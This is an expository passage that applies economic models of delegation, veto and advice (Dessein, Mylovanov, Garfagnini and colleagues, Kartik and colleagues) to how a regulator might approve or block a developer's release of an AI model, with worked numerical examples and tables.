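Marino (2007) reached the opposite conclusion in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. His examples of vetoes include managers who need approval for an investment and school districts in Oregon and New York that must put their spending plans to the voters. In his model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the agent from low-quality projects that the agent would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are likely enough.

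Marino and Mylovanov both suggested that the disagreement with Dessein comes from the status quo, which is low in Marino's model and higher in Dessein's. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that the crucial assumption is how likely the different states are. Dessein's comparison treats all states as equally likely. In the table above, the veto helps in states between 0.3 and 0.4. If those states were common enough, the gain there would outweigh the losses elsewhere, even with Dessein's status quo. With these numbers, the state would have to be more than three times as likely to fall between 0.3 and 0.4 as in an equally wide band between 0.4 and 0.7. This assumes that the states within each row remain equally likely, so the players' behaviour doesn't change.

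The requirement is less strict when a veto means no release. A veto is then better than delegation if the state is more than twice as likely to lie between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.2. For AI, this means a veto without independent evidence is most useful when many of the models a developer wants to release should hardly be released at all, and much less useful when some access should be given to most models and the disagreement is about how much.

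### Choosing what happens after a veto

Dessein takes the status quo as given, but Mylovanov lets the principal choose it, which changes the comparison. In the same example, suppose a rejected proposal leads to an action of 0.9. The developer asks for θ + 0.1 when that is below 0.9, and for 0.9 otherwise. The principal approves because each request below 0.9 is closer to the principal's ideal than 0.9 would be. If the developer asks for more than 0.9, the principal rejects the request and the developer gets 0.9 anyway. The outcome is the same as with the best cap, a loss of 0.0087, but the principal does not have to promise to approve anything.

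Mylovanov calls the general result the veto-power principle. Leaving lotteries aside, a principal with a veto and a suitable default can achieve anything it could have achieved by committing to a list of permitted actions. The exception is an agent that wants more than the principal in low states and less in high ones, such as a developer that sticks to its launch plan and responds too little to its test results. Even then, only some outcomes cannot be achieved, and in Mylovanov's example of such an agent, a default of 1/2 gives the principal the best result available.

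A veto requires less commitment than delegation within limits, but the principal still has to fix the default in advance and give up almost every other power. Suppose the principal could also impose an action of 0.5. A proposal of 0.55 would reveal a state of 0.45, and the principal would substitute 0.5. The developer would then exaggerate, and both would be worse off. A regulator that can amend proposals may therefore do worse than one that can only reject them.

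The default is harder to carry over to AI. In this example it must be exactly 1 − b, or 0.9. With a default of 0.8, the principal would reject a request for 0.85, because it would infer that the state is 0.75, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.85. With a default above 0.9, the developer would push for more than 0.9. A regulator that rejected a proposal would therefore have to put the model into almost unrestricted use, and the more closely the developer was aligned with the principal, the more open the default would have to be. Legislatures are unlikely to pass such a rule, so the veto-power principle lends little support to a veto that keeps a model off the market.

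A partial default is more realistic. Mylovanov mentions a US appropriations act for 2006 that assigned $340 million to a system for tracking foreign visitors but held back $160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan. An AI law could similarly allow access for vetted customers by default and require approval for anything wider. This would not necessarily be an improvement, because when all states are equally likely and the bias is 0.1, a default of 0.4 leaves the principal slightly worse off than a default of no release.

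### A developer that wants release whatever the facts

Some developers may want the widest release they can get, whatever their tests show. The principal learns nothing from such a developer by offering a list of permitted options, because the developer always picks the widest one. Xiaoxiao Hu and Haoran Lei show in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* that the principal can still learn something by using a veto if it commits to vetoing at random.

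In their example, an adviser proposes a mild or an aggressive policy to a policy maker. Each policy suits one of two equally likely states. The policy maker gains 1 from the suitable policy, loses 3 from the unsuitable one and gets 0 if nothing changes. In either state, the adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from no change. Without information, the policy maker would keep the status quo. Instead it promises to approve every mild proposal and half of the aggressive ones, chosen at random. The adviser then expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal, so it loses nothing by proposing the suitable one. If it does, the policy maker's expected payoff is ½·1 + ½·½·1 = 3/4.

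Hu and Lei prove that the best rule has this form whenever the principal is more risk-averse than the agent when choosing among the new options. Each report leads to one particular option or to a veto, never to a lottery between several new options. When the options form a continuous scale, the principal vetoes only above some threshold, and does so more often as the agent asks for more.

For AI, restricted release could correspond to the mild policy and full release to the aggressive one. The regulator would have to refuse half the applications for full release, even though it would believe each time that full release was right. It would be strongly tempted to approve them. If the developer expected that, it would apply for full release every time. Approving every application would then be worth ½·1 − ½·3 = −1 to the regulator, so it would have to refuse them all. The rule also depends on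 the developer telling the truth when it gains nothing by lying. If the regulator misjudged the developer's preferences even slightly, the developer would always make the same proposal.

### Two conflicts that offset each other

A developer and a veto holder can disagree about which release is best and about whether any release is worth its cost. Chiba and Leong (2023), in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, show that these disagreements can partly cancel out. In their model, a principal chooses project 1, project 2 or neither. Only one of the projects can succeed, each is equally likely to be that one, and the agent has a signal about which it is. Success with project 1 is worth 1 to both players. Success with project 2 is worth less than 1 to the principal and may be worth more or less than that to the agent. The principal also bears a cost if a project goes ahead,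 and both players learn this cost before they decide. In the first case Chiba and Leong consider, the agent bears none of the cost and so always wants one of the projects to go ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that the signal is right 60 per cent of the time and that project 2 is worth 0.7 to the principal. A principal that trusts the agent approves project 1 if the cost is below 0.6 and project 2 if it is below 0.42. Suppose also that the agent values project 2 at 0.7, and so has no bias between the projects, and that its signal favours project 2. If the cost is equally likely to take any value in a wide range, the agent's expected payoffs from proposing project 1 and project 2 are in the ratio of 0.24 to 0.18. The agent therefore proposes project 1, which is more likely to fail but also more likely to be approved, a choice Chiba and Leong call pandering.

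An agent that values project 2 at 1.5 is clearly biased towards it but still reports honestly, because the bias offsets the temptation to propose whichever project the principal likes best. The agent prefers to propose project 2 when its signal favours project 2 (by 0.38 to 0.24) and project 1 when its signal favours project 1 (by 0.36 to 0.25).

Full delegation is never best in this case, because an agent that pays none of the cost never chooses to do nothing. Whether a veto is better than advice does not depend simply on the bias. If the agent conveys no information, a principal that receives advice can still choose project 1, while a veto holder may have to choose between project 2 and nothing. AI developers that would bear little of the harm from a release have a similar reason to pander. They may propose the version that a regulator is most likely to approve instead of the one their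 tests support.

### When the only choice is release or no release

In all these examples the developer can vary what it proposes. If the only options are release and no release, a developer that wants a release can propose only that, so a veto cannot distort its proposal. Garfagnini and colleagues found that informative advice is equivalent to delegation when there are two options, and this result therefore extends to a veto.

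In the release example, a veto holder that receives a proposal knows only that the developer's signal s is above the developer's cutoff. If such proposals are good on average, the veto holder approves them all, and the outcome is the same as under delegation. If they are bad on average, it rejects them all and gets zero. An uninformed veto is therefore worth the larger of zero and the value of delegation. With a bias of 1, both arrangements are worth 0.125. With a bias of 5, delegation is worth −0.094, and the veto raises this to zero by blocking every release, including releases of safe models.

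The veto can make a difference only if the veto holder would withhold the model without further information. If a safe release brings a gain of G and an unsafe one a loss of R, this is the case when the prior probability of safety is below R/(G + R), which is 2/3 in the example. At or above 2/3, the veto holder would be willing to release an untested model. The developer's wish to release can only raise the probability of safety or leave it unchanged, so the veto holder approves however biased the developer is. Below 2/3, the veto holder approves only if the developer's bias is not too large. With the test signals from the example, the limits are as follows:

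| Prior probability that the model is safe | Largest bias at which the veto holder approves |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 7 |
| 2/3 or more | no limit |

A regulator in this position can block every release from a developer it distrusts, but it cannot tell that developer's dangerous models from its safe ones without gathering evidence independently.

### What changes when restricted release is possible

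Garfagnini and colleagues do not consider a third option, but it is easy to add the previous section's restricted release to their example. Restricted release has half the benefit of a full release and a quarter of the harm. With a bias of 1, a developer that is free to choose uses restricted release when the chance of safety is between 1/3 and 0.6, and full release when it is above 0.6. This is worth 0.151 to the principal.

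If an uninformed principal has a veto, it rejects requests for restricted release and approves requests for full release. This is because a restricted release benefits the principal only if the model is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, and the models for which the developer would request one average about 47 per cent. The developer responds by requesting full release whenever the chance of safety is at least 50 per cent. The principal gains 0.014 because the most doubtful models stay off the market, but loses 0.040 because models with a 50 to 60 per cent chance of being safe are now released without restrictions, so the value falls from 0.151 to 0.125. An uninformed veto holder can end up rejecting the more cautious proposals because a request for restrictions reveals that the developer has doubts.

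A very biased developer produces the opposite result. With a bias of 5, delegation with both options is worth −0.050. The veto holder can get 0.061, as much as under a legal ban on full release, by rejecting every full release and approving every restricted one. It has no reason to approve a full release, because this developer wants one so often that the veto holder learns little from the request. The models that the developer would rather release fully than with restrictions have an average chance of safety of 2/3, at which a full release is worth nothing to the principal.

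With a bias of 3, the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. In one equilibrium the veto holder approves only full releases, which is worth zero. In another it approves only restricted ones, which is worth 0.080, twice the value of delegation. But the second equilibrium holds only if the veto holder treats an unexpected request for full release as a bad sign. If it considered which models the developer would want to release fully, it would find that they are safe about 71 per cent of the time, and it would approve the request.

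### Which equilibrium to expect

Political scientists and economists have argued over this kind of ambiguity for decades. They studied the closed rule of the US House of Representatives, under which members must accept or reject a committee's bill without amending it. In 1987 Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel analysed a fairly simple equilibrium of the veto game, and in 2001 Vijay Krishna and John Morgan described a more complicated and more informative one. According to Lubensky and Schmidbauer, the two pairs disagreed about whether a veto conveys more information than cheap talk because they compared different equilibria.

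Lubensky and Schmidbauer prove that Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium is the most informative one, which supports Dessein's use of it, but a more informative equilibrium is not necessarily better for the principal. They point to a less informative equilibrium that gives the principal exactly the same payoff as full delegation. In the example with a status quo of 0.4, the developer behaves as in the table up to a state of 0.8 and then asks for 0.9 in every higher state. The veto holder would reject a request for more than 0.9 because it would take it as evidence that the status quo was right. This effectively caps the developer's choice, and the principal's gain from the cap exactly offsets the 0.0013 it loses elsewhere because of the veto. Dessein's case against the veto is therefore weaker if the players can settle on this equilibrium.

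A veto game also has many more equilibria than cheap talk. In cheap talk, once the end of the lowest interval of states is fixed, the rest of the equilibrium is determined, because the principal must respond to each message with the action it likes best. A veto holder only needs to prefer the proposal to the status quo, so many different proposals are possible at each step. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that this multiplicity is a less serious problem with Mylovanov's default, because the equilibrium he studied is then the most informative one and at least as good for both players as any other.

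In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) tested the theory in the laboratory. Two biased committee members gave information to a legislature. Under the open rule, which corresponds to advice, the legislature could then make any decision. Under the closed rule, it had to choose between one member's proposal and the status quo. The members' information improved the legislature's decisions despite their biases, although more extreme biases made them less informative. Lubensky and Schmidbauer regard the experiment as some support for Gilligan and Krehbiel's approach to choosing an equilibrium. However, a second committee member gives the legislature a way to check the first. An AI regulator usually hears from only one developer about a given model, so it would probably learn less than the legislature did in the experiment.

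According to Chiba and Leong, earlier models found that the closed rule is better than the open rule only when the committee's bias is small. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) uses roll-call votes to estimate how far the sponsors of bills are from the rest of the House, and finds that the House was less likely to consider a bill under the closed rule when its sponsor was more biased. This supports the theory's ranking of vetoes and advice, but the House never lets a sponsor enact a bill alone, so its records cannot show whether a veto is better than delegation.

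## A veto holder with evidence of its own

In the previous section's release example, the veto holder knew only that the developer wanted to release its model, so it had to approve every proposal or none. Suppose now that an outside party holds the veto and runs its own tests before it decides. It shares the principal's preferences, valuing a safe release at +1, an unsafe one at −2 and no release at 0. The developer has a bias of 1.

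Each side has one test, which gives a result between 0 and 1, and the two tests are equally good. They are also independent, so if we knew whether the model was safe, one side's result would not help us predict the other's. Neither side can show its result to the other.

The earlier calculations gave a value of 0.125 if the developer decides alone and 0.167 if the outside party ignores the developer and relies on its own test. A single party that saw both results and shared the principal's preferences would get 4 ln 2 − 5/2, or about 0.273, which is the most any arrangement can achieve with these two tests.

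Garfagnini and colleagues compare three ways of combining the evidence. In the first, the outside party hears the developer's recommendation and then decides. In the second, taken from Li and Suen's *Delegating Decisions to Experts* (2004), the outside party looks at its own result first and hands the decision to the developer only if that result is inconclusive. In the third, release requires both parties' consent, as in the committees analysed in Li, Rosen and Suen's *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (2001). Mutual consent is closest to a regulator's veto, since the developer must want to release the model and the regulator must agree.

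### Why a veto makes the developer less careful

When release needs both parties' consent, the developer's choice matters only if the outside party approves. The developer should therefore consider what it would want given that approval. Economists call this pivotal reasoning, because a party considers only the cases in which its own choice decides the outcome. Approval is favorable evidence about the model, so the developer can propose a release on evidence that would be too weak if it were deciding alone.

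The size of the effect follows from two equations. Let x be the developer's cutoff and y the outside party's. The equations are simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the model is safe divided by the probability that it is not. The odds are 1 before any tests, and a signal of s changes them to s/(1−s). A party with a cutoff of c approves a safe model with probability 1 − c² and an unsafe one with probability (1−c)², so its approval multiplies the odds by (1+c)/(1−c).

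With a bias of 1, the developer gains 2 from a safe release and loses 2 from an unsafe one, so it wants odds of at least 1. The outside party wants odds of at least 2. At its cutoff each party is just indifferent, given that the other approves:

x/(1−x) · (1+y)/(1−y) = 1 for the developer,

y/(1−y) · (1+x)/(1−x) = 2 for the outside party.

The first equation simplifies to x = (1−y)/2. Substituting this into the second gives y² + 3y − 2 = 0, so y is about 0.56 and x about 0.22. A developer that would have needed a signal of 0.50 to release the model on its own authority now proposes release at 0.22. At that signal the model has a 22 per cent chance of being safe, but the outside party's approval would raise the chance to 50 per cent, the minimum this developer requires.

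The cutoffs get there by mutual adjustment. If the developer kept its cutoff at 0.50, the outside party could approve everything above 0.40, and the arrangement would be worth 0.225. But the developer's best reply to 0.40 is 0.30. The outside party then trusts proposals less and raises its own cutoff to 0.52, the developer goes down to 0.24, and so on. In equilibrium the principal's expected value is

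½(1−x²)(1−y²) − (1−x)²(1−y)² = 0.326 − 0.117 = 0.209.

Some of the developer's leniency is sensible. Even an unbiased developer would lower its cutoff, from 0.67 to 0.44, because the second test can do some of the screening. The harm comes from lowering it much further. Still, 0.209 is well above what either party could achieve alone, and the developer benefits too. Its expected payoff is 0.535, compared with 0.5 from deciding alone, because the second test catches some releases that it would have regretted. Li and colleagues likewise find that committees make better decisions for their members than delegation does. The developer benefits only when the conflict is moderate. With a bias of 5, it would rather decide alone.

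The outside party in this equilibrium rejects about half of the proposals it receives. A developer that expects someone else to check its work has good reason to submit doubtful models, so a high rejection rate is weak evidence that a regulator is obstructive or that a developer is reckless.

A veto leads to more bad proposals when the outside party has its own test, because the developer counts on that test to stop the worst models. In Marino's model, a veto deterred bad proposals.

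The same reasoning applies to juries. In their survey *Decision-making in Committees* (2009), Li and Suen point out that requiring two votes for acceptance instead of one need not lower the acceptance rate, because each member then votes for acceptance less cautiously. They cite a 1998 finding by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that a jury that must be unanimous to convict may convict more innocent defendants, and acquit more guilty ones, than a jury that decides by simple majority.

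### Advice and conditional delegation

If the outside party decides after hearing a recommendation, it needs two cutoffs. It releases the model at a signal of y₁ or more if the developer recommends release, and at a higher signal of y₂ or more if the developer advises against it. The developer's advice matters only when the outside party's signal lies between the two. With the same odds calculation, the three conditions are

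y₁/(1−y₁) · (1+x)/(1−x) = 2,

y₂/(1−y₂) · x/(2−x) = 2,

x/(1−x) · (y₁+y₂)/(2−y₁−y₂) = 1.

The solution is x = 2 − √3, or about 0.27, with y₁ at about 0.54 and y₂ at about 0.93. The principal's value is 0.218.

| Arrangement | Developer's cutoff | Outside party's cutoff | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides alone | 0.50 | – | 75% | 25% | 0.125 |
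| Outside party decides alone | – | 0.67 | 56% | 11% | 0.167 |
| Both must consent | 0.22 | 0.56 | 65% | 12% | 0.209 |
| Outside party decides after advice | 0.27 | 0.54 or 0.93 | 67% | 12% | 0.218 |
| One party sees both results | – | – | 73% | 9% | 0.273 |

The developer is more careful when it gives advice than when it shares a veto because its choice decides the outcome in different cases. Under mutual consent, its choice is decisive whenever the outside party's signal is above 0.56, including when the results are best. Under advice, the outside party releases models with the best results whatever the developer recommends. The recommendation therefore matters only in less promising cases, where the developer has less reason to recommend release on weak evidence. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that the principal strictly prefers advice to mutual consent.

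They also prove that conditional delegation gives exactly the same outcome as advice with two messages. The outside party withholds the model if its own signal is below 0.54, releases it if the signal is above 0.93 and lets the developer decide in between. In this example, it rejects 54 per cent of models and approves 7 per cent on its own, and delegates the other 39 per cent. When the developer is given the decision, it learns that the outside party's signal was between the two thresholds. A developer giving advice assumes the same when it considers whether its advice will matter. The developer therefore uses a cutoff of 0.27 in both cases.

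The arrangement in the fourth row of the table would be hard to apply to AI. It lets the outside party release a model against the developer's advice, and a regulator is unlikely to have that power over a company's product. Without that power, advice with two messages becomes mutual consent, and the value falls back to 0.209.

A regulator could recover the difference by asking the developer to say how strong its case is. Recommendations with three grades instead of two are worth 0.220 in the example, and Garfagnini and colleagues show that finer recommendations can generally beat conditional delegation. They don't apply this to a veto, but their equations are easy to adapt to a developer that can withhold a model or submit it as either a weak or a strong case. In equilibrium, the developer withholds the model when its signal is below 0.04 and calls the case strong when its signal is above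 0.28. The outside party approves a strong case when its own signal is above 0.53, and a weak one only when its signal is above 0.91. This too is worth 0.220, even though nobody can force a release. The developer has no reason to call every case strong, because it too loses from an unsafe release, and a weak label protects it from approval on mediocre evidence.

Repeated rounds of voting can have the same effect. Li and Suen describe a committee that votes again if its two members disagree. Each learns something from the other's first vote, and a member with a borderline signal may change its mind. If delay is harmful, both members also have a reason to exaggerate less in the first round, so a slow procedure can lead to better decisions, though the improvement has to outweigh the harm from the delay.

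### Publishing the outside party's results

So far the outside party has not disclosed its result. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) considers a principal whose evidence is public because it is the prediction of an algorithm the principal designed. The principal can act on the prediction or delegate to an agent who has private information and may have different aims. In this model, delegation is optimal only if the principal would make the same decision as the agent after seeing the agent's information.

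Publication makes a large difference in the release example. Suppose the outside party publishes a signal of y before the developer decides. The developer then combines both signals and wants to release the model if its own is at least 1 − y. Given y, the expected value of the developer's decision to the principal is y³. This is never negative, so an outside party with a veto would approve every proposal. It is also never less than 3y − 2, the value of releasing the model outright. All values of y are equally likely, so the expected value averages 1/4.

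When the developer has a bias of 1, a veto is worth 0.250 if the outside party publishes its result first and 0.209 if it doesn't. Delegation after publication is also worth 0.250, although the two parties still disagree about some borderline models. Publication helps because the developer then sees both results in full and, with a bias of 1, uses them almost as the principal would. With a bias of 5, publication raises the value of a veto by less, from about 0.182 to 0.191.

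This calculation assumes that the model and the tests are fixed. A developer that knew the tests in detail might train its next model to pass them, and the results would then be weak evidence of safety. The outside party could perhaps publish the results but keep the test questions secret.

### Committing to ignore some of the evidence

An outside party that keeps its evidence private can gain by promising in advance to be more lenient than it will later want to be. Under mutual consent, if it commits to approving proposals at a signal of 0.50 instead of 0.56, its approval becomes less reassuring, so the developer raises its own cutoff from 0.22 to 0.25. The value rises slightly, from 0.209 to 0.211, which is the most a fixed cutoff can achieve here.

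Commitment gains more when the developer gives advice. The best pair of cutoffs with commitment lowers the cutoff after a recommendation to release from 0.54 to about 0.41, and the cutoff after a recommendation against release from 0.93 to about 0.82. The developer's cutoff rises from 0.27 to 0.38, and the value rises from 0.218 to 0.227. For a case where the outside party would be indifferent about releasing an untested model, Garfagnini and colleagues prove that commitment helps and that the outside party has an incentive to lower both cutoffs at least slightly.

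The promise is hard to keep. Suppose the developer recommends release and the outside party's own signal is 0.45. Together these imply a 65 per cent chance that the model is safe, below the two-thirds the outside party requires. Under the rule, the outside party must release the model anyway. If the model then proved unsafe, a regulator in that position would have to explain why it had disregarded its own test. If the developer expects the regulator to give in to that pressure and block the release, it will go back to recommending release at 0.27.

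### Poor tests and copied tests

The ranking assumes that the outside party's tests are as good as the developer's. Garfagnini and colleagues suggest a simple way to relax this assumption: a party's signal is informative with some probability and pure noise otherwise. They warn that for some kinds of signal an equilibrium may not exist or may not be unique, but the example can still be solved. The outside party doesn't know whether a given result is noise. The developer's test is as good as before, so delegation is always worth 0.125.

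| Chance that the outside party's result is informative | Outside party decides alone | Both must consent | Outside party decides after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167 | 0.209 | 0.218 |
| 75% | 0.087 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| 50% | 0.021 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

Advice loses its advantage over mutual consent because a party with poor tests never has strong enough evidence to release a model against the developer's recommendation. When the chance of an informative test result is 30 per cent, the veto is worse than delegation. The outside party rejects about a quarter of models on evidence that is mostly noise, and the developer still relies on the outside party enough to lower its own cutoff from 0.50 to 0.46. The outside party would do better to approve every proposal, but it cannot keep itself from acting on a bad test result. In this example, the problem arises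 when the chance of an informative result is between 20 per cent and a little under half. Below 20 per cent, the outside party approves everything, so the veto does no harm.

The outside party becomes stricter as its tests improve. It would reject 24 per cent of all models if its tests were informative 30 per cent of the time, 43 per cent if they were informative half the time, and 56 per cent if they were always informative. Li and colleagues find the same pattern in committees, where a member with better information casts the decisive vote more often. Here the decisive vote is a rejection, because release requires both parties' consent.

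The value of the outside party's evidence also depends on its independence from the developer's. Suppose the outside party reruns the developer's test and gets an identical result. It then knows everything the developer knows and can hold the developer to the principal's cutoff of 2/3. Mutual consent and advice are both worth 0.167, which is better than delegation but well below the value with a separate test, because a copied test doesn't correct the errors in the developer's results. If both sides mistook the copy for independent evidence, they would use the cutoffs of 0.22 and 0.56 and release every model with a signal above 0.56. That would reduce the value to 0.150, less than the outside party could get by ignoring the developer's proposal. An evaluator that relies on the developer's own test suite should therefore not treat agreement with the developer as confirmation.

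When the decision maker has better evidence, an expert's advice can also become much less informative, as Ishida and Shimizu find in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*. In an example with two signals, even the slightest conflict of interest stops all communication. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, explains part of the reason. An expert has reason to be precise because the decision maker may act badly on vague advice, but that reason is weaker when the decision maker has its own data and will choose reasonably well anyway. A second effect, which works through risk, favours communication. Communication doesn't break down completely in the release example because there are only two options and a signal can be arbitrarily strong. If the outside party could also choose among several levels of access, it might no longer rank advice above mutual consent.

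A larger bias narrows the gaps but doesn't change the ranking. With a bias of 5, mutual consent is worth 0.182 and advice 0.183. An outside party with equally good tests can get 0.167 from its own evidence alone, however biased the developer is.

To set any of these cutoffs, each party must also know the other's preferences. With a bias of 1, the developer's best cutoff under mutual consent is half the distance between the outside party's cutoff and 1. If the developer expects a strict outside party with a cutoff of 0.80, it will propose any model with a signal above 0.10. If it expects a lenient one with a cutoff of 0.20, it will propose only models with a signal above 0.40.

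## When the developer does not know what the veto holder will accept

The cutoffs in the previous section depend on each side knowing how much evidence the other requires. A developer submitting an AI model may not know this, for instance because the regulator is new or has just changed its leadership. The developer must then choose between a modest request that will probably pass and an ambitious one that the regulator may reject outright.

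Kartik and colleagues study this choice on the same line as Romer and Rosenthal's model. The status quo is at 0 and the proposer's favourite option is at 1, but only the veto holder now knows its own favourite, v. The paper discusses salespeople, prosecutors and legislatures, but not AI. Applied to AI, the line again represents the scope of release, from none to unrestricted, and a regulator accepts anything up to 2v.

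The developer's private test results, which mattered so much in the earlier sections, have no role here.

### One offer or a menu

Suppose every v between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the developer's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and 1. If it makes a single offer a, veto holders with v below a/2 reject it, and its expected loss is

a/2 + (1 − a/2)(1 − a)².

The best single offer is 2/3. A third of veto holders reject it, and the expected loss is 11/27, or about 0.407. A developer that insists on 1 faces a veto half the time and has an expected loss of 0.5.

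A menu of several options works better. If the developer adds unrestricted release to its offer of 2/3, veto holders with v above 5/6 switch to it and nobody else changes their choice. Adding smaller options is riskier. Some veto holders who would have rejected everything will accept one, but some who would have accepted a larger option will also choose a smaller one. In this example, every smaller option down to zero is still worth adding.

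| Options offered | Veto holders who reject them all | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 0.407 |
| 2/3 and 1 | 33% | 0.389 |
| 1/2 and 1 | 25% | 0.375 |
| 1/3, 2/3 and 1 | 17% | 0.352 |
| Everything from 0 to 1 | 0% | 0.333 |

Kartik and colleagues call the last row full delegation. In this case the developer delegates to the veto holder, which gets exactly what it wants. If the developer knew v, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, its expected loss would be 0.167. Not knowing v doubles that loss, even though the developer writes the menu and can commit to it.

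A developer would have to build and test every version it offers, so a short list is more realistic than a continuous range. Replacing the best single offer with the three-option list achieves three quarters of the gain from replacing it with the full menu. The regulator depends on the developer for these options because it cannot approve a version that nobody has built.

If the developer can make only one offer, the veto holder may try to influence that offer by speaking first. Kartik and colleagues compare their menus with a 1989 model by Steven Matthews, in which the veto holder can send a free, non-binding message before the proposal. At most two messages are useful, a threat to veto and a signal of agreement. With the numbers above, veto holders with v below about 0.79 make the threat and receive an offer of 0.59, while the others signal agreement and receive an offer of 1. The developer's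 expected loss is 0.379, which is lower than with a single offer and no message but higher than with the full menu. Every veto holder also does at least as well under the full menu.

A law can also create a menu. In US criminal trials, a jury may convict a defendant of a less serious offence included in the one charged, such as manslaughter instead of murder. Kartik and colleagues treat this as a rule that lets the jury choose anything between acquittal and the full charge. A licensing law could similarly let a regulator approve any release narrower than the one requested. In the example, this rule would let a developer limited to one application per model apply for full release and lose 0.333 instead of 0.407. The power to amend proposals was harmful in an earlier section because it led the developer to exaggerate its evidence, but the developer in this model has no evidence to exaggerate.

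### When to leave options out

Removing options from the middle of a menu is a gamble, as it was when the principal wrote the list, because some choices move down to the lower edge of the gap and others move up to the upper edge. If the developer withdraws everything between 0.4 and 0.8 and all values of v are equally likely, the average outcome stays the same but outcomes are more spread out. With squared losses, this raises the developer's expected loss by about 0.011.

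If low values of v are more common than high ones, removing the middle also lowers the average. Full delegation is therefore optimal whenever the density of v decreases between 0 and 1 and the developer's payoff is concave, meaning that each further step of access is worth no more to it than the one before. Kartik and colleagues prove that the developer could not improve on the full menu even by including lotteries between options.

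A decreasing density is sufficient but not necessary for full delegation to be optimal. Let f be the density of v and F(v) the probability that the veto holder's ideal is below v. With squared losses, full delegation is optimal if F(v) − (1 − v)f(v) increases with v. The density can therefore rise, as long as its proportional growth rate never exceeds 2/(1 − v). If it rises faster, full delegation is still optimal for a sufficiently risk-averse developer. These results assume that the veto holder might want no release at all. If the developer knew that v was at least 0.2, it would have no reason to offer less than 0.4, which any such veto holder would accept.

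The opposite policy is no compromise, where the developer offers only 1. It suits a developer whose payoff is proportional to access, because such a developer cares only about the average outcome. If the density of v is increasing, removing options raises that average. With a density of 2v, for example, the full menu gives an average scope of 2/3, while offering only 1 gives 3/4, because three quarters of veto holders accept. With squared losses, offering only 1 is never optimal, because a slightly lower offer barely reduces the developer's payoff when accepted and wins over some veto holders who would have refused 1.

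Between these extremes, the developer sets a minimum c and offers everything from c to 1. Lowering the minimum wins over some veto holders whose ideal is just below c/2, but those with ideals between c/2 and c, who would have accepted c, now get less. With squared losses, the best minimum balances this cost, on the left, against the gain on the right:

2(1 − c)[F(c) − F(c/2)] = ½f(c/2)[1 − (1 − c)²].

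With a density of 2v, the best minimum is c = 1/2. The developer's expected loss is then 0.161, compared with 0.167 for the full menu, 0.193 for the best single offer and 0.25 for an offer of 1. Most of the benefit comes from offering a range, and the choice of minimum matters much less.

Kartik and colleagues show that a menu of this form is optimal for linear losses, squared losses or a mixture of the two, if the density is log-concave. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions meet this condition, but a polarised distribution, in which the regulator is probably either very cautious or very permissive, does not. If the distribution is polarised and the developer's payoff is proportional to access, the best menu may contain a range of narrow releases plus unrestricted release, with nothing in between.

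### Less choice for a likely ally

This case reverses the ally principle, under which an agent gets more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's. The table compares three beliefs the developer could hold about the veto holder, from least to most favourable for the developer, again assuming squared losses.

| Density of v | Average v | Smallest option offered | What a veto holder with v = 0.3 gets |
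|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all values equally likely) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2v | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3v² | 0.75 | 0.73 | No release |

As the veto holder becomes more likely to share the developer's preferences, the developer worries less about a veto and withdraws the smaller options. A cautious regulator is therefore worse off if the developer believes it is probably permissive. In the first row, the regulator gets exactly what it wants. In the second, it accepts more access than it would like. In the third, it rejects everything, although both sides would have preferred a release of 0.3 to none.

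Kartik and colleagues prove the reversal for menus that run from some minimum up to 1. They count the veto holder's preferences as closer to the developer's only if the new density divided by the old one increases with v throughout the range, as it does from each row of the table to the next. If the shift towards the developer's preferences meets only a weaker condition, the best menu can become larger.

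More certainty about v can have the same effect as closer preferences. In one example, v is normally distributed around 0.45. As the spread shrinks, the minimum rises towards 0.9, which is what the developer would offer if it knew that v was 0.45. The effect of the status quo is less clear, because a law that already allowed some restricted access could lead the developer to offer either more or less choice above that level.

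The clearest real example that Kartik and colleagues give is a dispute over funding for the Iraq war. In 2007 Congress passed a bill that required US troops to withdraw by April 2008, and President George W. Bush vetoed it. Congress then replaced the deadline with vague metrics that left him more discretion, presumably to avoid another veto rather than because it had come to trust his judgment. But presidents also know things that Congress doesn't, and Kartik and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to separate the two motives in data. It would be similarly difficult to tell whether a developer that offered a regulator several versions of a model valued the regulator's judgment or expected a refusal.

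### Asking again after a veto

A menu with a minimum works only if the developer can commit to it. After a rejection, the developer would want to offer something smaller, and a regulator that expects this has reason to reject the first menu. The full menu avoids this problem because the developer has nothing left to add.

In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) study a proposer who makes one offer per period until the veto holder accepts. Both sides value an agreement less the later it comes, but only slightly less per period if they are patient. A seller that can cut its price tomorrow has a similar problem, because patient buyers will not pay a high price today. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that such a seller loses its power over the price.

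Something similar can happen with vetoes. The developer first proposes a wide release and narrows its request after each refusal. The most permissive regulators accept first, which Ali and colleagues call skimming. If both sides are patient, the regulator can wait until the offer is close to the regulator's ideal, so the outcome approaches that of the full menu.

Whether this hurts the developer depends on what it could have achieved otherwise. If all values of v between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the developer's loss is the square of the shortfall from full release, the full menu is its best option anyway, and repeated offers reduce its average loss from 0.407 with a single offer to nearly 0.333. If v instead has density 2v and the developer's payoff is proportional to access, it would rather make one final offer of 1, which leaves it on average 0.25 short of full release, compared with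 0.333 under skimming.
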